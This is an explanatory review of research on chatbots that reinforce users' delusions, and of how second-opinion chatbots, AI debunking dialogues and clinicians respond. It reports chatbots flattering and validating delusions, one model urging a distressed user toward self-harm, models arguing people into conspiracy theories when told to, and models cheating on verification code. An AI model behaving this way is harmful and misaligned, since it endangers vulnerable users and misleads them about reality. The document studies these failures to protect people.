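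Accounts differ on how quickly Gemini told Brooks that his scenario was impossible. KIOS writes that it "eventually" did, while DT Next implies that it did as soon as he described the scenario. The reporters' transcript covers only ChatGPT, so it doesn't show which account is right. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the transcript, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features, but Brooks's therapist did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. If Vasan is right, the episode might have been subsiding for other reasons by the time Brooks asked Gemini. Nobody can know whether the silence would have been enough without Gemini.

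### The same story from the middle

The New York Times reporters wanted to know whether other chatbots would have resisted the story from the start, so they tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. They gave both models excerpts of fewer than 20 messages from various points in Brooks's conversation and asked them to write the next reply. Both responded much as ChatGPT had, whichever excerpt they were given. At one point Brooks wrote that he had never doubted the chatbot, was obsessed with the conversation and had not eaten that day. Both models confirmed his breakthroughs and encouraged him to eat.

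Gemini had rejected the story when Brooks described it from scratch, but a Gemini model went along with it in the reporters' test. The most likely explanation is the way a model receives a conversation. The software sends it the earlier messages, each labelled as the user's or the model's own. In the test, Lawrence's praise was labelled as the model's own, and after several messages of praise from the same speaker, more praise is a likely continuation. Toner compares chatbots to improvising actors who build on the scene so far.

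Gemini also received the whole theory and its supposed uses in one description, which made the theory much easier to recognise as implausible. In the long conversation, each new claim had gone only a little beyond the last.

Journalists ran this experiment on one man's conversation, and they did not report how many replies they collected or which version of Gemini Brooks had used at work. Researchers have since tested the effect of conversation history more carefully.

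### What the history does to the answer

In *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) gave five models different amounts of the same conversation. A researcher had played the user, "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation, and an early version of GPT-5 had written the replies. The models answered worrying messages from Lee with no earlier conversation, with the first 50 turns or with all 116. The study used twelve of these messages, including a plan to stop psychiatric medication, under all three conditions, and four more only with the full history.

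Raters who did not know which model had written a reply scored it from 0 to 3 on several behaviours. The risk score averages four of them, including accepting the delusion as true. The safety score averages another four, including challenging the delusion and referring Lee to outside help.

| Model | Average risk | Average safety | Effect of the history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 | Risk already 1.65 with no history, no significant change |
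| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 | Risk rose from 0.90 with none to 2.08 with all of it |
| GPT-4o (2024 release) | 1.51 | 0.37 | Risk rose from 0.77 with none to 2.12 with all of it |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 | Safety rose from 1.96 to 2.79 after 50 turns, then fell to 2.47 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 | Safety rose from 1.71 to 2.71 after 50 turns |

The results for GPT-4o and Gemini fit the explanation of the New York Times test, but Grok's do not, because it failed even without a conversation history. When Lee wrote in his first message that his reflection was a malevolent being, Grok told him to drive an iron nail through the mirror while reciting a psalm backwards. A fresh context gives little protection if the model treats the opening message as a cue to write fiction.

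Claude and GPT-5.2 became safer with the conversation history because it gave them evidence that Lee was unwell. Without it, GPT-5.2 treated his claim that he was the simulation's administrator as a metaphor and offered to help turn it into a creative manifesto. A fresh context therefore removes information as well as pressure, so it is better suited to judging whether a theory is true than whether the person who holds it is ill.

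One further message told each model that the conversation was a test and asked it to evaluate the replies. Gemini, which had been helping to build the delusion, answered that it had "reinforced, and systematized" it. GPT-4o defended its replies. Given the same conversation history, Gemini responded very differently when asked to judge the conversation than when asked to continue it.

The study is limited because it used a single invented conversation, and the researchers collected only one reply for nearly every combination of model, message and history. They generated five extra replies in two cases and found them largely consistent. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* quotes Luke Nicholls, who led the work, as saying that the better models show that safer behaviour is technically feasible.

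### Real conversations and real apps

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used conversations from real users instead. The researchers took 589 excerpts of up to about 20 messages from the chat logs of 18 people in the Stanford collection. They gave a model each excerpt up to one of the user's messages, and the model wrote the next reply. For the next message they went back to the original transcript, so the model never saw its own earlier replies. GPT-5.1 then judged each reply for 16 behaviours. In the original study, its labels under the same definitions had agreed only moderately well with those of human raters.

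Every model the researchers tested showed fewer delusional behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion, than the chatbots in the original conversations. The original rate was 86.2%, which is high partly because the researchers had chosen harmful passages. The rate was 15.6% for GPT-5.4, 64.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 70% for Grok 4.20. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from Alibaba, rarely endorsed delusions but discouraged self-harm or violence in only 5% of the relevant replies, compared with 63.2% for GPT-5.4.

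Models generally responded worse when they were given more history. When the researchers added another 350 earlier messages before the passage, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. GPT-5.4 also showed more delusional behaviour as the history grew, which seems to contradict the finding that GPT-5.2 became safer. However, Nicholls and colleagues compared no history with 50 turns, whereas Moore and colleagues mostly started from a passage that already showed the loop and added hundreds of messages. A good model might respond more safely once it has some evidence of a delusion, then gradually become less safe as the conversation goes on, though neither study tested this directly.

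Both studies reached the models through an API (application programming interface), which lets developers send text to a model without the consumer app. A person who wants a second opinion will normally use the app. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared the API with the app for ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5. A language model played a troubled or conspiracy-minded user in 56 conversations of 20 turns each, with the same 14 openings for each combination of model and access route. Research assistants pasted half the conversations into the ChatGPT website by hand, and two of them graded every reply.

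Testing a chatbot through its API can make the product look better or worse than it is. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as on the website, where it referred the user to help 40 times as often. ChatGPT-5 did slightly worse on the website. Moore and colleagues found a similar gap when they replayed conversations through GPT-4o. Its rate of delusional behaviour was 50.3%, compared with 86.2% in the original conversations, even though GPT-4o had written most of them. They suspect that memory and hidden instructions in the original product account for some of the difference.

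A model's name is also an unreliable guide to its behaviour over time. Kirgis and colleagues compared their API results for ChatGPT-5 from October 2025 with another group's results from August, using the same conversation openings. In August, harmful behaviour outweighed protective behaviour by about ten to one, and by October the ratio had reversed. Year-old advice about which chatbot to trust may describe quite a different product from the current one.

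### Which models did better

Recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic did best in these tests at exposing a false belief. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) simulated users in distress, each in one version with a delusion and one without. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave any support to the delusion in fewer than 5% of replies, compared with 41% for Meta's Llama-3.3-70B and 53% to 61% for three smaller open models. When the users were distressed but not deluded, all six models stayed below 6% on the same measure, so the weaker models' problem was specific to delusions. A small open model can run privately and for free on a home computer, but on this evidence it is a poor choice for a second opinion.

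A chatbot that recognises a problem does not always send the user elsewhere. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one for each day of a simulated slide into psychosis. By day 21, GPT-5.1 Instant was consistently treating the user's experiences as a clinical problem, but it never advised him to step away from the chatbot. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 first gave that advice on day 7. Gemini 2.5 Pro and three other models took the user's claims at face value throughout.

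Newer models are not reliably safer. In DelusionEval, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 showed more delusional behaviour than the older GPT-4-turbo, though the rate was sharply lower in GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 4.7 was about twice as likely as the smaller, older Claude Haiku 4.5 to express friendship, romance or other signs of a relationship. The newest models in these studies were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20. Companies have released others since, which need to be tested separately.

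The five studies tested what chatbots write, and none measured whether a real user gave up a belief after reading it. Brooks's case is still the best evidence here on that question.

### How to ask for a second opinion

The most detailed public instructions are in *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, by the pseudonymous writer eggsyntax (2025). The guide, posted on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, is for people who believe they have made a discovery with a chatbot's help. The procedure below broadly follows the guide and adds precautions suggested by the studies above. Nobody has tested either version in a trial.

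1. Choose a large, current model from another provider, one that the person has never talked to about the theory. If a friend or relative is helping, they should choose it together.
2. Use a fresh context. A new account is best. Otherwise, open a temporary chat, or turn off personal instructions and memory, which ChatGPT has on by default.
3. Decide beforehand what the answer will count for, and write it down. The man with the gravity theory might agree that if the model puts his chances below 10%, he will hold the letter until a physicist has read it.
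4. Summarise the claim on one page, as somebody else's work. Include the evidence and the boldest consequences, and leave out the first chatbot's praise. A summary that mentions "a new way of looking at numbers" but omits the levitation machine will get a kinder answer than it should.
5. Ask how likely the claim is to be true, what the strongest objections are and what test would decide the matter.
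6. Save the reply and close the chat. Do not take it back to the first chatbot, which may explain it away.
7. Carry out the test in the real world, if it is safe, then take the claim, the result and the most serious objection to a human expert.

The wording of the question affects the answer, because a chatbot can pick up what the user hopes to hear. Both prompts below are about the gravity theory.

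| Biased prompt | Neutral prompt |
|---|---|
| I've discovered that gravity is a kind of vibration. | Someone has proposed that gravity is a kind of vibration, and that an electric coil driven at the right frequency will weigh less. |
| My AI research partner and I have worked on this for three weeks, and it says nobody has thought of it before. | He worked on it for three weeks with a chatbot. Some projects like this are sound and others are mistaken. I have attached a one-page summary. |
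| Can you confirm that the maths works? | How likely is it that the main claim is true? Give a percentage and your reasons. |
| How can I make the argument stronger before I write to the space agency? | What are the strongest objections? Is there one error that would sink the whole theory? |
| Most physicists are too closed-minded to see it. | What measurement would best separate this theory from ordinary physics, and what result does each predict? |

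The left-hand prompt presents the theory as the user's own achievement, cites an endorsement and asks only for help. Eggsyntax warns that models often validate work that appears to belong to the person asking. The right-hand prompt mentions the chatbot too, but as a fact that could count for or against the theory. The guide's own prompt also asks for a 200-word summary first, so the reader can check that the model has understood the theory.

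A prompt can be biased towards doubt as well. If the sister writes, "Explain to my brother why his crackpot theory is wrong", the second system will probably do so, and her brother will have good reason to ignore the answer. It is better if they agree on the wording before either of them sees an answer. She also needs his permission before giving his private conversations to another company.

A model asked for objections will find some to any theory, including a correct one, so finding them is not evidence against this one. The objections are useful because somebody can check them. If one is that an equation adds metres to seconds, the brother can look at the equation himself. The percentage is more informative because the model could have given a high one, but nobody should treat it as a precise measurement.

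The guide asks readers to state a numerical prediction in advance, register it publicly and run an experiment designed to prove it wrong. In a comment, Charlie Steiner objects that plenty of good science has no hypothesis or experiment and that strict rules could feel like a weapon against the people they are meant to help. Eggsyntax agrees with much of this but fears that readers who have been fooled would assume any exception covers them. The strict rule seems better for someone in a loop, because it would delay a sound theory by a few weeks, whereas an exception would let them avoid ever testing an unsound one.

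Users can ask a second AI system to check a claim, but anyone in danger needs urgent help from a person. Nicholls and colleagues collected five extra replies from Grok to a veiled suicidal message, and four of the replies encouraged the user.

A relative who is worried about the user's health rather than his theory can ask a separate question that includes what the neutral prompt leaves out, such as how little he sleeps and how his behaviour has changed. GPT-5.2 and Claude both responded better to Lee once they had this kind of information. A worrying answer is a reason to call a doctor. If the relative already thought a call was necessary, a reassuring answer is no reason to delay it.

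### How a second opinion goes wrong

A person who dislikes the first answer can always ask again. Suppose each system has a 10% chance of wrongly endorsing a false theory, and that their errors are independent. The chance that at least one of ten systems endorses it is:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

So he has roughly a two-in-three chance of finding a system that agrees with him, and he may then forget the nine that disagreed. Regenerating a reply creates the same problem. The remedy is to decide in advance how many systems to ask, preferably one or two, and to count every answer.

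Agreement among several systems is also weaker evidence than it seems, whether they accept a theory or reject it. Companies train their models on much of the same text and by similar methods, so the models' mistakes are unlikely to be independent. For example, Claude and Gemini both continued Brooks's story when given the same excerpt.

The user can also fall into a new loop with the second system. Someone whose theory has just failed may ask the new chatbot how to repair it, and eggsyntax warns that over a long discussion it may begin to fool them too. In the Nicholls experiment, Gemini's score for challenging the delusion fell from 1.75 with no history to 0.25 after 50 turns. Nicholls also suggested to 404 Media that the more users like a model, the more they may trust what it tells them about reality. If so, someone who feels that the new chatbot saved them should probably avoid long conversations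 with it. One question and perhaps one request for clarification are enough. This brevity also distinguishes a second opinion from the persuasion experiments, in which an AI system debates a belief with the person over several turns.

A second system may reject an idea that is right. These studies tested models on delusional, conspiratorial or distressed users and included hardly any theories that were unusual but sound, so a model that dismissed everything would have done well. Sterna and colleagues say Claude Haiku 4.5 medicalised the conversation too early, by treating mild odd experiences as a clinical matter from day 3. Eggsyntax points out that real scientists use language models too, and that a chatbot's involvement does not make an idea false. This is another reason to let a test or a human expert decide whether the idea is right.

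There are some claims that no chatbot can check. If a woman believes that her colleagues are plotting against her, a second system has only her account of them, just as the first did. It can suggest other reasons why they didn't invite her to lunch, but it cannot ask them. Finding out whether a program works requires running it. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, who reviewed Brooks's theory for the New York Times, said that a language model asked for code to verify something will often cheat.

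A second model is least useful when the user believes the first one has become conscious. *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT*, another LessWrong guide, is for people whose chatbot has chosen a name for itself and expressed gratitude for its new identity. They could ask another model whether this is possible, but its answer would depend heavily on how its developer trained it. When Lee asked with no earlier conversation, GPT-4o denied having any consciousness, while Claude Opus 4.5 called its own inner life "genuinely uncertain". Neither answer is evidence about the user's own chatbot. The user can also dismiss a denial by saying that the company has silenced the model. It may help more to show the user that other people's chatbots have made the same announcement, often under the same name, with the guide mentioning "Nova" as a common choice.

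## Having an AI system argue against the belief

Gemini gave Allan Brooks a verdict and left him to act on it. An AI system can also argue with someone over several turns and respond to each reason they give for the belief. Researchers have tested this kind of persuasion in randomised experiments with thousands of people, far more than in any trial of LEAP. But most participants were survey respondents who believed in a conspiracy theory, and probably few were in a reinforcing loop.

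### The 2024 experiments

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) started this line of research with two online experiments on American adults, who were paid to take part. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and gave the evidence for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo condensed the answer into one sentence, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The analysis included only people who rated it at least 50.

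About 60% of them then discussed the theory with GPT-4 Turbo for three rounds, which took 8.4 minutes on average. The researchers gave the model each person's reasons and rating and instructed it to argue against the theory. The other participants, the control group, talked to the model about something unrelated, such as whether they preferred dogs or cats. Without this group, the results would be hard to interpret, because people who give an extreme rating often give a milder one the second time, even if nothing has changed their minds.

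Belief fell by 16.8 points more in the group that discussed its theories than in the control group in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second. After the conversations in the first experiment, 27.4% of the people who had discussed their theory rated it below the midpoint, compared with 2.4% of the control group. The researchers followed up with participants in this experiment after ten days and after two months, and found no significant change since the conversation. Even if everyone who missed the follow-up had returned to their original level of belief, a difference of 12.7 points would have remained.

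A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 claims by the model as true. Belief did not fall among participants who had named a real conspiracy, such as the CIA's MK Ultra experiments. This is weak evidence that the model would not talk people out of true beliefs, because these participants made up only about 1% of the sample.

The exact figures may still change. *Science*, which published the article, later attached a warning to it. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the screening rules in the analysis did not match those in the manuscript, and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. The corrected data record from September 2026, *Data from* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), has 2,044 believers in the main analyses, down from 2,190 in the original article. It still shows a fall in belief of about 20% that lasted two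 months.

Many of the follow-up studies come from the same team, which lists them in *Human-AI dialogue research* (Rand, Pennycook and Costello), so independent replication matters. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments of their own (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

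### Which ingredient did the work

The conversations differed from an ordinary argument because the AI was polite, seemed neutral, wrote at length and knew a great deal. To find out which features mattered, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) changed one at a time in an experiment with 1,290 believers, reported in *Just the Facts*.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief, in points |
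|---|---|
| Original version | 10.9 |
| AI informs and does not try to persuade | 11.6 |
| AI's replies are about half as long | 13.8 |
| Researchers present the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants know beforehand that the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| AI tries to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version, in which the AI argued without facts, did clearly worse than the original. The AI told more stories and appealed more to the harm that conspiracy theories do, but this had little effect. The other features may still matter somewhat, since the experiment could reliably detect only differences of six or seven points. Even so, a family has little reason to hide the AI's aim. Telling people about it weakened the AI's effect by at most a few points on average, whereas a man who later finds out that his sister secretly used an AI to change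 his mind may not trust her again.

A second experiment, with 903 people and the newer GPT-5.2, tested whether the AI could reduce belief without a conversation. Belief fell by 14.6 points after a full dialogue, by 11.8 after a single message that answered the person's own reasons, and by 1.4 after a chat about something else. Costello and colleagues estimate that the single message had 79% of the dialogue's effect, with a plausible range from 58% to 101%.

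This result favours the short second opinion over the long debate, because the second opinion gets most of the benefit with much less risk of a new attachment. It also suggests that the one-page summary the user gives the second system should include the reasons that actually convinced him, even if they look weak on paper, so that the reply can address them. A reply that only gives an "extremely low" probability doesn't address those reasons.

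The content of the arguments seems to matter more than whether they come from a machine. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports a preregistered experiment with 955 people in which the same arguments also worked when people thought a human was making them. Esther Boissin, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that many people reconsider when they get clear evidence that addresses their belief directly.

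PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* also reports that people who thought they were talking to an AI used slightly simpler language but did not argue very differently.

Costello and colleagues pooled three experiments and found that each extra point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale was associated with a further 2.1-point fall in belief, but belief still fell by 10.7 points among people with fairly low trust. Participants rated their trust in AI "like ChatGPT" in general. Someone who thinks his own chatbot is uniquely awake might trust it completely and dismiss every other system as a mere program, and no experiment has tested that case.

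### When there are few facts to offer

Language models have been trained on decades of rebuttals to conspiracy theories about the moon landing. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tried the method on theories too new to have such a record. They recruited 472 believers within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, and 1,042 after the killing of the political activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025.

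Belief fell about seven points more than in a control group that discussed an unrelated topic, roughly half the effect for older theories. The dialogue reduced belief more than a fixed list of the known facts did, by 5.6 points in the Trump experiment and 6.5 in the Kirk one. With almost nothing known about the gunman who shot at Trump, the model argued less from evidence and more often advised patience or asked open questions.

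The debunking dialogues had mixed effects on beliefs about later events. Police arrested a second gunman two months after the first attempt on Trump, and people who had been through the dialogue were less likely to think that the truth about this gunman would stay hidden. In the Kirk experiment, the dialogue did not significantly affect beliefs about a later attack on a church in Michigan.

A user's private belief is often more like these recent events than like the moon landing. A model can use plenty of evidence from physics textbooks to argue against the theory that gravity is a vibration, but it has far less evidence against a suspicion about colleagues and would mostly have to advise patience, as it did in the Trump experiment.

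### The same method in reverse

An AI system that can argue people out of a belief can also argue them into one. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a chatbot argue for or against it. With a version of GPT-4o that had almost no safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The ordinary version of GPT-4o promoted conspiracies just as readily and nearly as effectively. In both experiments, people rated the chatbot's arguments as stronger when it was promoting the theory, although a pooled analysis later in the paper suggests the opposite.

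Telling the chatbot to use only accurate information cut the rise in belief to 4.6 points, and the chatbot stayed about as good at debunking as before. The remaining rise came largely from true facts selected in a misleading way, much as in Chandra and colleagues' simulation of a truthful but sycophantic chatbot.

When the researchers told newer models to promote a theory, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory anyway, and belief fell by 14.0 points. So a user who asks a second system to make the best case for his theory may become more convinced of it, even if the same system would have rejected the theory when asked a neutral question.

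Afterwards, the researchers told these participants that the chatbot had misled them, and a second AI conversation rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. This result comes closest of those here to interrupting a loop, because an AI had strengthened the belief and the correction discredited both that AI and its claims. James and Chad Nicholls learned something similar from the news. But the participants had gained their new confidence only minutes earlier, and none had spent savings or lost friends over it.

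### Flattery in personal quarrels

Those experiments used chatbots instructed to mislead. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines how ordinary flattery from chatbots affects people who ask for advice about their own lives. The researchers first gave 11 models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. When the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong, the models still sided with the writer 51% of the time.

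In the main experiment, 800 people recalled a real quarrel and discussed it for eight rounds with one of two chatbots. One was about as sycophantic as leading commercial models, and the other was not. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point (25%) more in the right than those who talked to the other one. They were also 10% less willing to apologise, try to improve the situation or change their behaviour. The experiment had no group without a chatbot, so part of the gap may come from the other chatbot making people less sure they were in the right.

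In a related experiment, 801 people read replies to imaginary disputes. Flattery had much the same effect whether people thought the reply came from a human or an AI. Whether the tone was warm or machine-like also made no significant difference, so making a chatbot sound colder would not solve the problem.

In a preprint of the same research, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that the sycophantic chatbot mentioned the other person in the quarrel less often and gave less attention to that person's point of view. This suggests that someone caught up in a grievance could ask a second AI system or a friend how the other person would describe what happened. The experiment did not test this question by itself.

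People rated the replies of the chatbot that flattered them 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A user may therefore find a second system's honest advice worse than what he is used to and return to the first chatbot.

### From survey respondents to people in a loop

None of these experiments specifically recruited people who had delusions or were prone to them. A few participants were presumably ill, but an average over thousands of people doesn't show how those few responded. In 2024, Costello and colleagues left open whether their method would work on more committed believers, such as people active in conspiracy groups.

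In the 2024 experiments, the AI tended to shift beliefs less when they mattered more to the person. Among people who gave their theory the highest rating for importance to their worldview, the effect was 5.8 points, less than half the average in either experiment. In *Just the Facts*, belief still fell by 8.0 points among people who called their theory very or extremely important, across the versions of the conversation that used evidence. But most participants' theories were about distant events, whereas the man with the gravity theory would have to give up a discovery that he believes is his own.

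Suppose he is 99.2% confident, as before, and a dialogue has the average effect on him. In the second *Just the Facts* experiment, dialogues lowered average belief from about 80% to about 67%, after allowing for the control group. If these ratings are probabilities, the odds fell from 4:1 to 2:1. Halving his odds would leave him 98.5% confident, while subtracting the same 13 points would leave him 86% confident. The 86% figure fits survey respondents better, because the most confident among them moved about as far as the rest. Nobody knows which figure is closer for a person in a loop, and at 86% he might still post the letter.

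The experiment also gave participants no chatbot that would support their belief afterwards, so the two-month follow-up is a poor basis for predicting what happens to someone who takes every objection back to the chatbot that helped him build his theory. Participants didn't have to seek out an argument either, because the researchers paid them to have one. Even so, 5% of the people assigned to the dialogue in the second *Just the Facts* experiment dropped out, compared with under 1% of those who got a single message.

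These findings seem to conflict with the advice that relatives should listen first and hold back their reasons. Facts accounted for most of the persuasion in the experiments, and people accepted them even when they thought they were in a debate. But participants who changed their minds did not lose face in front of their families, and the AI had a detailed answer to nearly everything they raised, which few relatives could provide. Costello and colleagues think people might persuade as well as the AI did if they had comparable evidence. That is a good reason to find a physicist who can talk to the brother.

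For someone who already has doubts and is willing to try, a short exchange with a second AI system seems reasonable. He should know its purpose, give his real reasons for the belief, and ask for accurate information on both sides. Three rounds were enough in the experiments, and there is no evidence that a much longer exchange would work better. If he has a fixed delusion, an AI's arguments are no substitute for psychological therapy, where a clinician can see how he is reacting and stop if necessary.

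## How clinicians assess and treat

Psychiatrists can offer treatments that friends and other AI systems cannot, including medication, hospital admission and psychological therapy. Researchers have tested these treatments in other psychotic illnesses, but the evidence for delusions linked to a chatbot consists only of case reports and expert opinion. Clinicians therefore usually follow ordinary psychiatric practice with some additions. They ask about the patient's chatbot use, read some of the conversation if the patient agrees, and check for mania, drug use, lost sleep and physical illness. They then assess the danger, treat the illness and agree with the patient on how to use chatbots afterwards. If the patient is in immediate danger, they deal with that first.

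### Asking about the chatbot

Patients seldom bring up their chatbot use themselves. *The Parallel Consultation* (Kahlon, Wallace and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on psychiatric patients' use of chatbots, cites a survey of 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21. Of those who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, 63.3% had told nobody about it. Those who had asked for advice were also more likely than other young people to have discussed their mental health with a doctor in the previous six months, so some of them probably saw a doctor and never mentioned the chatbot.

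Kahlon and colleagues suggest that clinicians tell patients that many people now use tools like ChatGPT for mental health support, and then ask whether they have tried one. The clinician would then ask what the patient found helpful before raising concerns, and return to the subject at later visits. InsideHook's *Therapists Should Ask Patients About Their AI Use, New Paper Advises* reports that Shaddy Saba of New York University, who co-wrote a *JAMA Psychiatry* paper on these conversations, compares them to asking about alcohol or drugs. In both cases, patients who expect disapproval have a reason to play down their use.

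If he does use a chatbot, the clinician needs more than the number of hours. These questions combine suggestions from several clinical papers:

- Which chatbot is it, and what does he use it for?
- Has he given it a name, and does he think it is conscious or wiser than people?
- Does he hide the conversations, or prefer them to seeing friends?
- Do the longest sessions fall on sleepless nights, or when he is drunk, high or in a crisis?
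- Has it commented on his diagnosis, his medication or his doctors?

The last question is the most urgent, because a patient may already have stopped taking a drug on the chatbot's advice. Kahlon and colleagues found no validated screening questions, so reassuring answers are only weak evidence that nothing is wrong. With the patient's permission, the clinician can also ask someone who lives with him the same questions.

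### Reading the conversation

Olisaeloka and colleagues suggest that clinicians review excerpts of the chat with the patient. A sensible selection would include the first appearance of the belief, the most recent long session and anything about medication or self-harm. Kahlon and colleagues advise looking at the patient's messages as well as the chatbot's conclusions, since the messages often show the illness more clearly.

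Reading the conversation can also correct a wrong impression of what the chatbot did. Kahlon and colleagues describe a 33-year-old man with schizophrenia who was stable on the antipsychotic paliperidone. He asked ChatGPT for routine advice about safety at home and gradually came to read its stock replies as warnings meant for him. He stopped his medication, checked his home more and more, and relapsed. A doctor who had heard only his account might have concluded that the chatbot was frightening him. A less flattering chatbot would probably not have helped, because the delusion lay in how he interpreted ordinary sentences.

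In another case, the chatbot strongly supported the delusion. For *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, Shah and Morrin (2026) obtained a transcript from a patient in London who had asked ChatGPT what mania was. It replied that mania usually brings a loss of insight, but that he was "checking in, wanting care", thus treating his question as evidence that he was well. A clinician who has read such an exchange knows what objection to expect when she gives the diagnosis.

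Even a full transcript may leave out relevant context from other chats. Shah and Morrin had the full transcript of one conversation, but the patient might have asked ChatGPT in a separate chat to be so supportive. Someone in the middle of a manic episode may also enjoy hearing the chatbot's praise again, so it may be better for the clinician to read the transcript alone at first and go through it with the patient once he has slept.

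### Looking for other causes

A delusion about a chatbot doesn't tell the doctor which illness the patient has. Tong and colleagues list four possibilities:

- He may have a primary psychotic illness, such as schizophrenia, that has taken AI as its theme.
- Stress connected with AI may have set off psychosis in someone already vulnerable.
- He may have a mood disorder, such as mania, with delusions that happen to be about AI.
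- The chatbot may have reinforced an overvalued idea, a belief that dominates someone's life without amounting to psychosis.

Published reports cannot reliably separate these possibilities, and a doctor in an emergency department may not be able to either. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, the published version of the Vanderbilt study, gives "unspecified psychosis" as the most common diagnosis, in eight of the 28 cases.

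Doctors need to check for mania early because it affects what they should prescribe. A manic person sleeps very little, talks fast and jumps between ideas. Antidepressants and stimulants can make mania worse, so a patient who takes either may need to reduce or stop it under supervision.

The clinician also asks about alcohol, drugs, supplements and prescribed medicines. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) lists published cases in which the chatbot was only one of several likely influences. A 41-year-old man who became paranoid while working long hours with AI tools was also short of sleep, used cannabis and anabolic steroids, and had previously become psychotic after taking drugs. A 60-year-old man developed paranoia and hallucinations from bromide poisoning after he followed misinformation from a chatbot and replaced his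 table salt with sodium bromide. Routine blood tests are not designed to detect bromide poisoning, so the doctor has to ask what the patient has been eating and taking.

A physical examination and basic blood tests are standard for a first episode. The London team checked his blood counts, kidney and liver function, and a marker of inflammation, tested for viral infections, and found nothing wrong. They did not scan his brain or record its electrical activity, because he had no neurological signs and his recent drug use could explain the episode. Confusion, fever or a seizure would have been a reason for further tests.

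Besides suicide, violence and self-neglect, the risk assessment should cover whatever the chatbot has encouraged the patient to do. ChatGPT gave the London patient branding advice for publicising his revelations. It also told him to sleep and not to leave his job without a plan, so the clinician cannot assume every suggestion was reckless. Finally, the clinician assesses the patient's capacity, meaning the ability to understand and weigh the information needed for a particular decision. Shah and Morrin recommend taking the chatbot into account in the capacity assessment when its advice conflicts with the doctors'.

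### London: no ChatGPT on the ward

Shah and Morrin's patient was a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history. At a recreational event he took about 10 grams of dried psilocybin mushrooms and a liquid preparation of the same drug, along with ketamine, cocaine and four beers. Over the next six nights he slept about five hours in total. He talked intensively to ChatGPT-4o for "post-psychedelic integration", and came to believe that his brain had been perfected and that scientists should study it. After about a week his partner and a friend went with him to an emergency department.

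The doctors gave him a sleeping tablet and one dose of a sedative. They also prescribed olanzapine, an antipsychotic that treats mania, but he refused it, citing the chatbot's advice. They judged that he lacked the capacity to consent to admission and detained him under the Mental Health Act, which allows up to 28 days for assessment and initial treatment. On the ward he agreed to take 5 milligrams of olanzapine a day. He also had three psychology sessions, occupational therapy and music therapy, and staff taught him about the limits of medical advice from AI. His care plan included "no ChatGPT", and his family had restricted his access to his laptop.

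Over two weeks his sleep returned to normal and his grandiose ideas faded. He went home, described the episode as a "drug, music, AI, spiritual psychosis" and agreed to stay off ChatGPT. He then spent six weeks in a private hospital, where staff at first found that he was hypomanic (mildly manic) and again had limited insight. He refused olanzapine there too, but this time he had the capacity to refuse, so the doctors stopped it. He continued with group therapy and recovered over the following weeks.

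Shah and Morrin think the drugs were the more likely cause and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative. The second admission gives this view some support because, if he kept his promise about ChatGPT, his elevated mood persisted or returned without it.

The ban also raised a legal question because the European Convention on Human Rights protects the right to receive information. Shah and Morrin considered the restriction proportionate because the man lacked capacity to decide about using the chatbot, and because staff set a time limit on the ban and kept reviewing it. The ban continued with his consent after he went home. He later gave the same prompt to a different language model, which suggested he speak to a doctor.

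### Noah and the missed tablets

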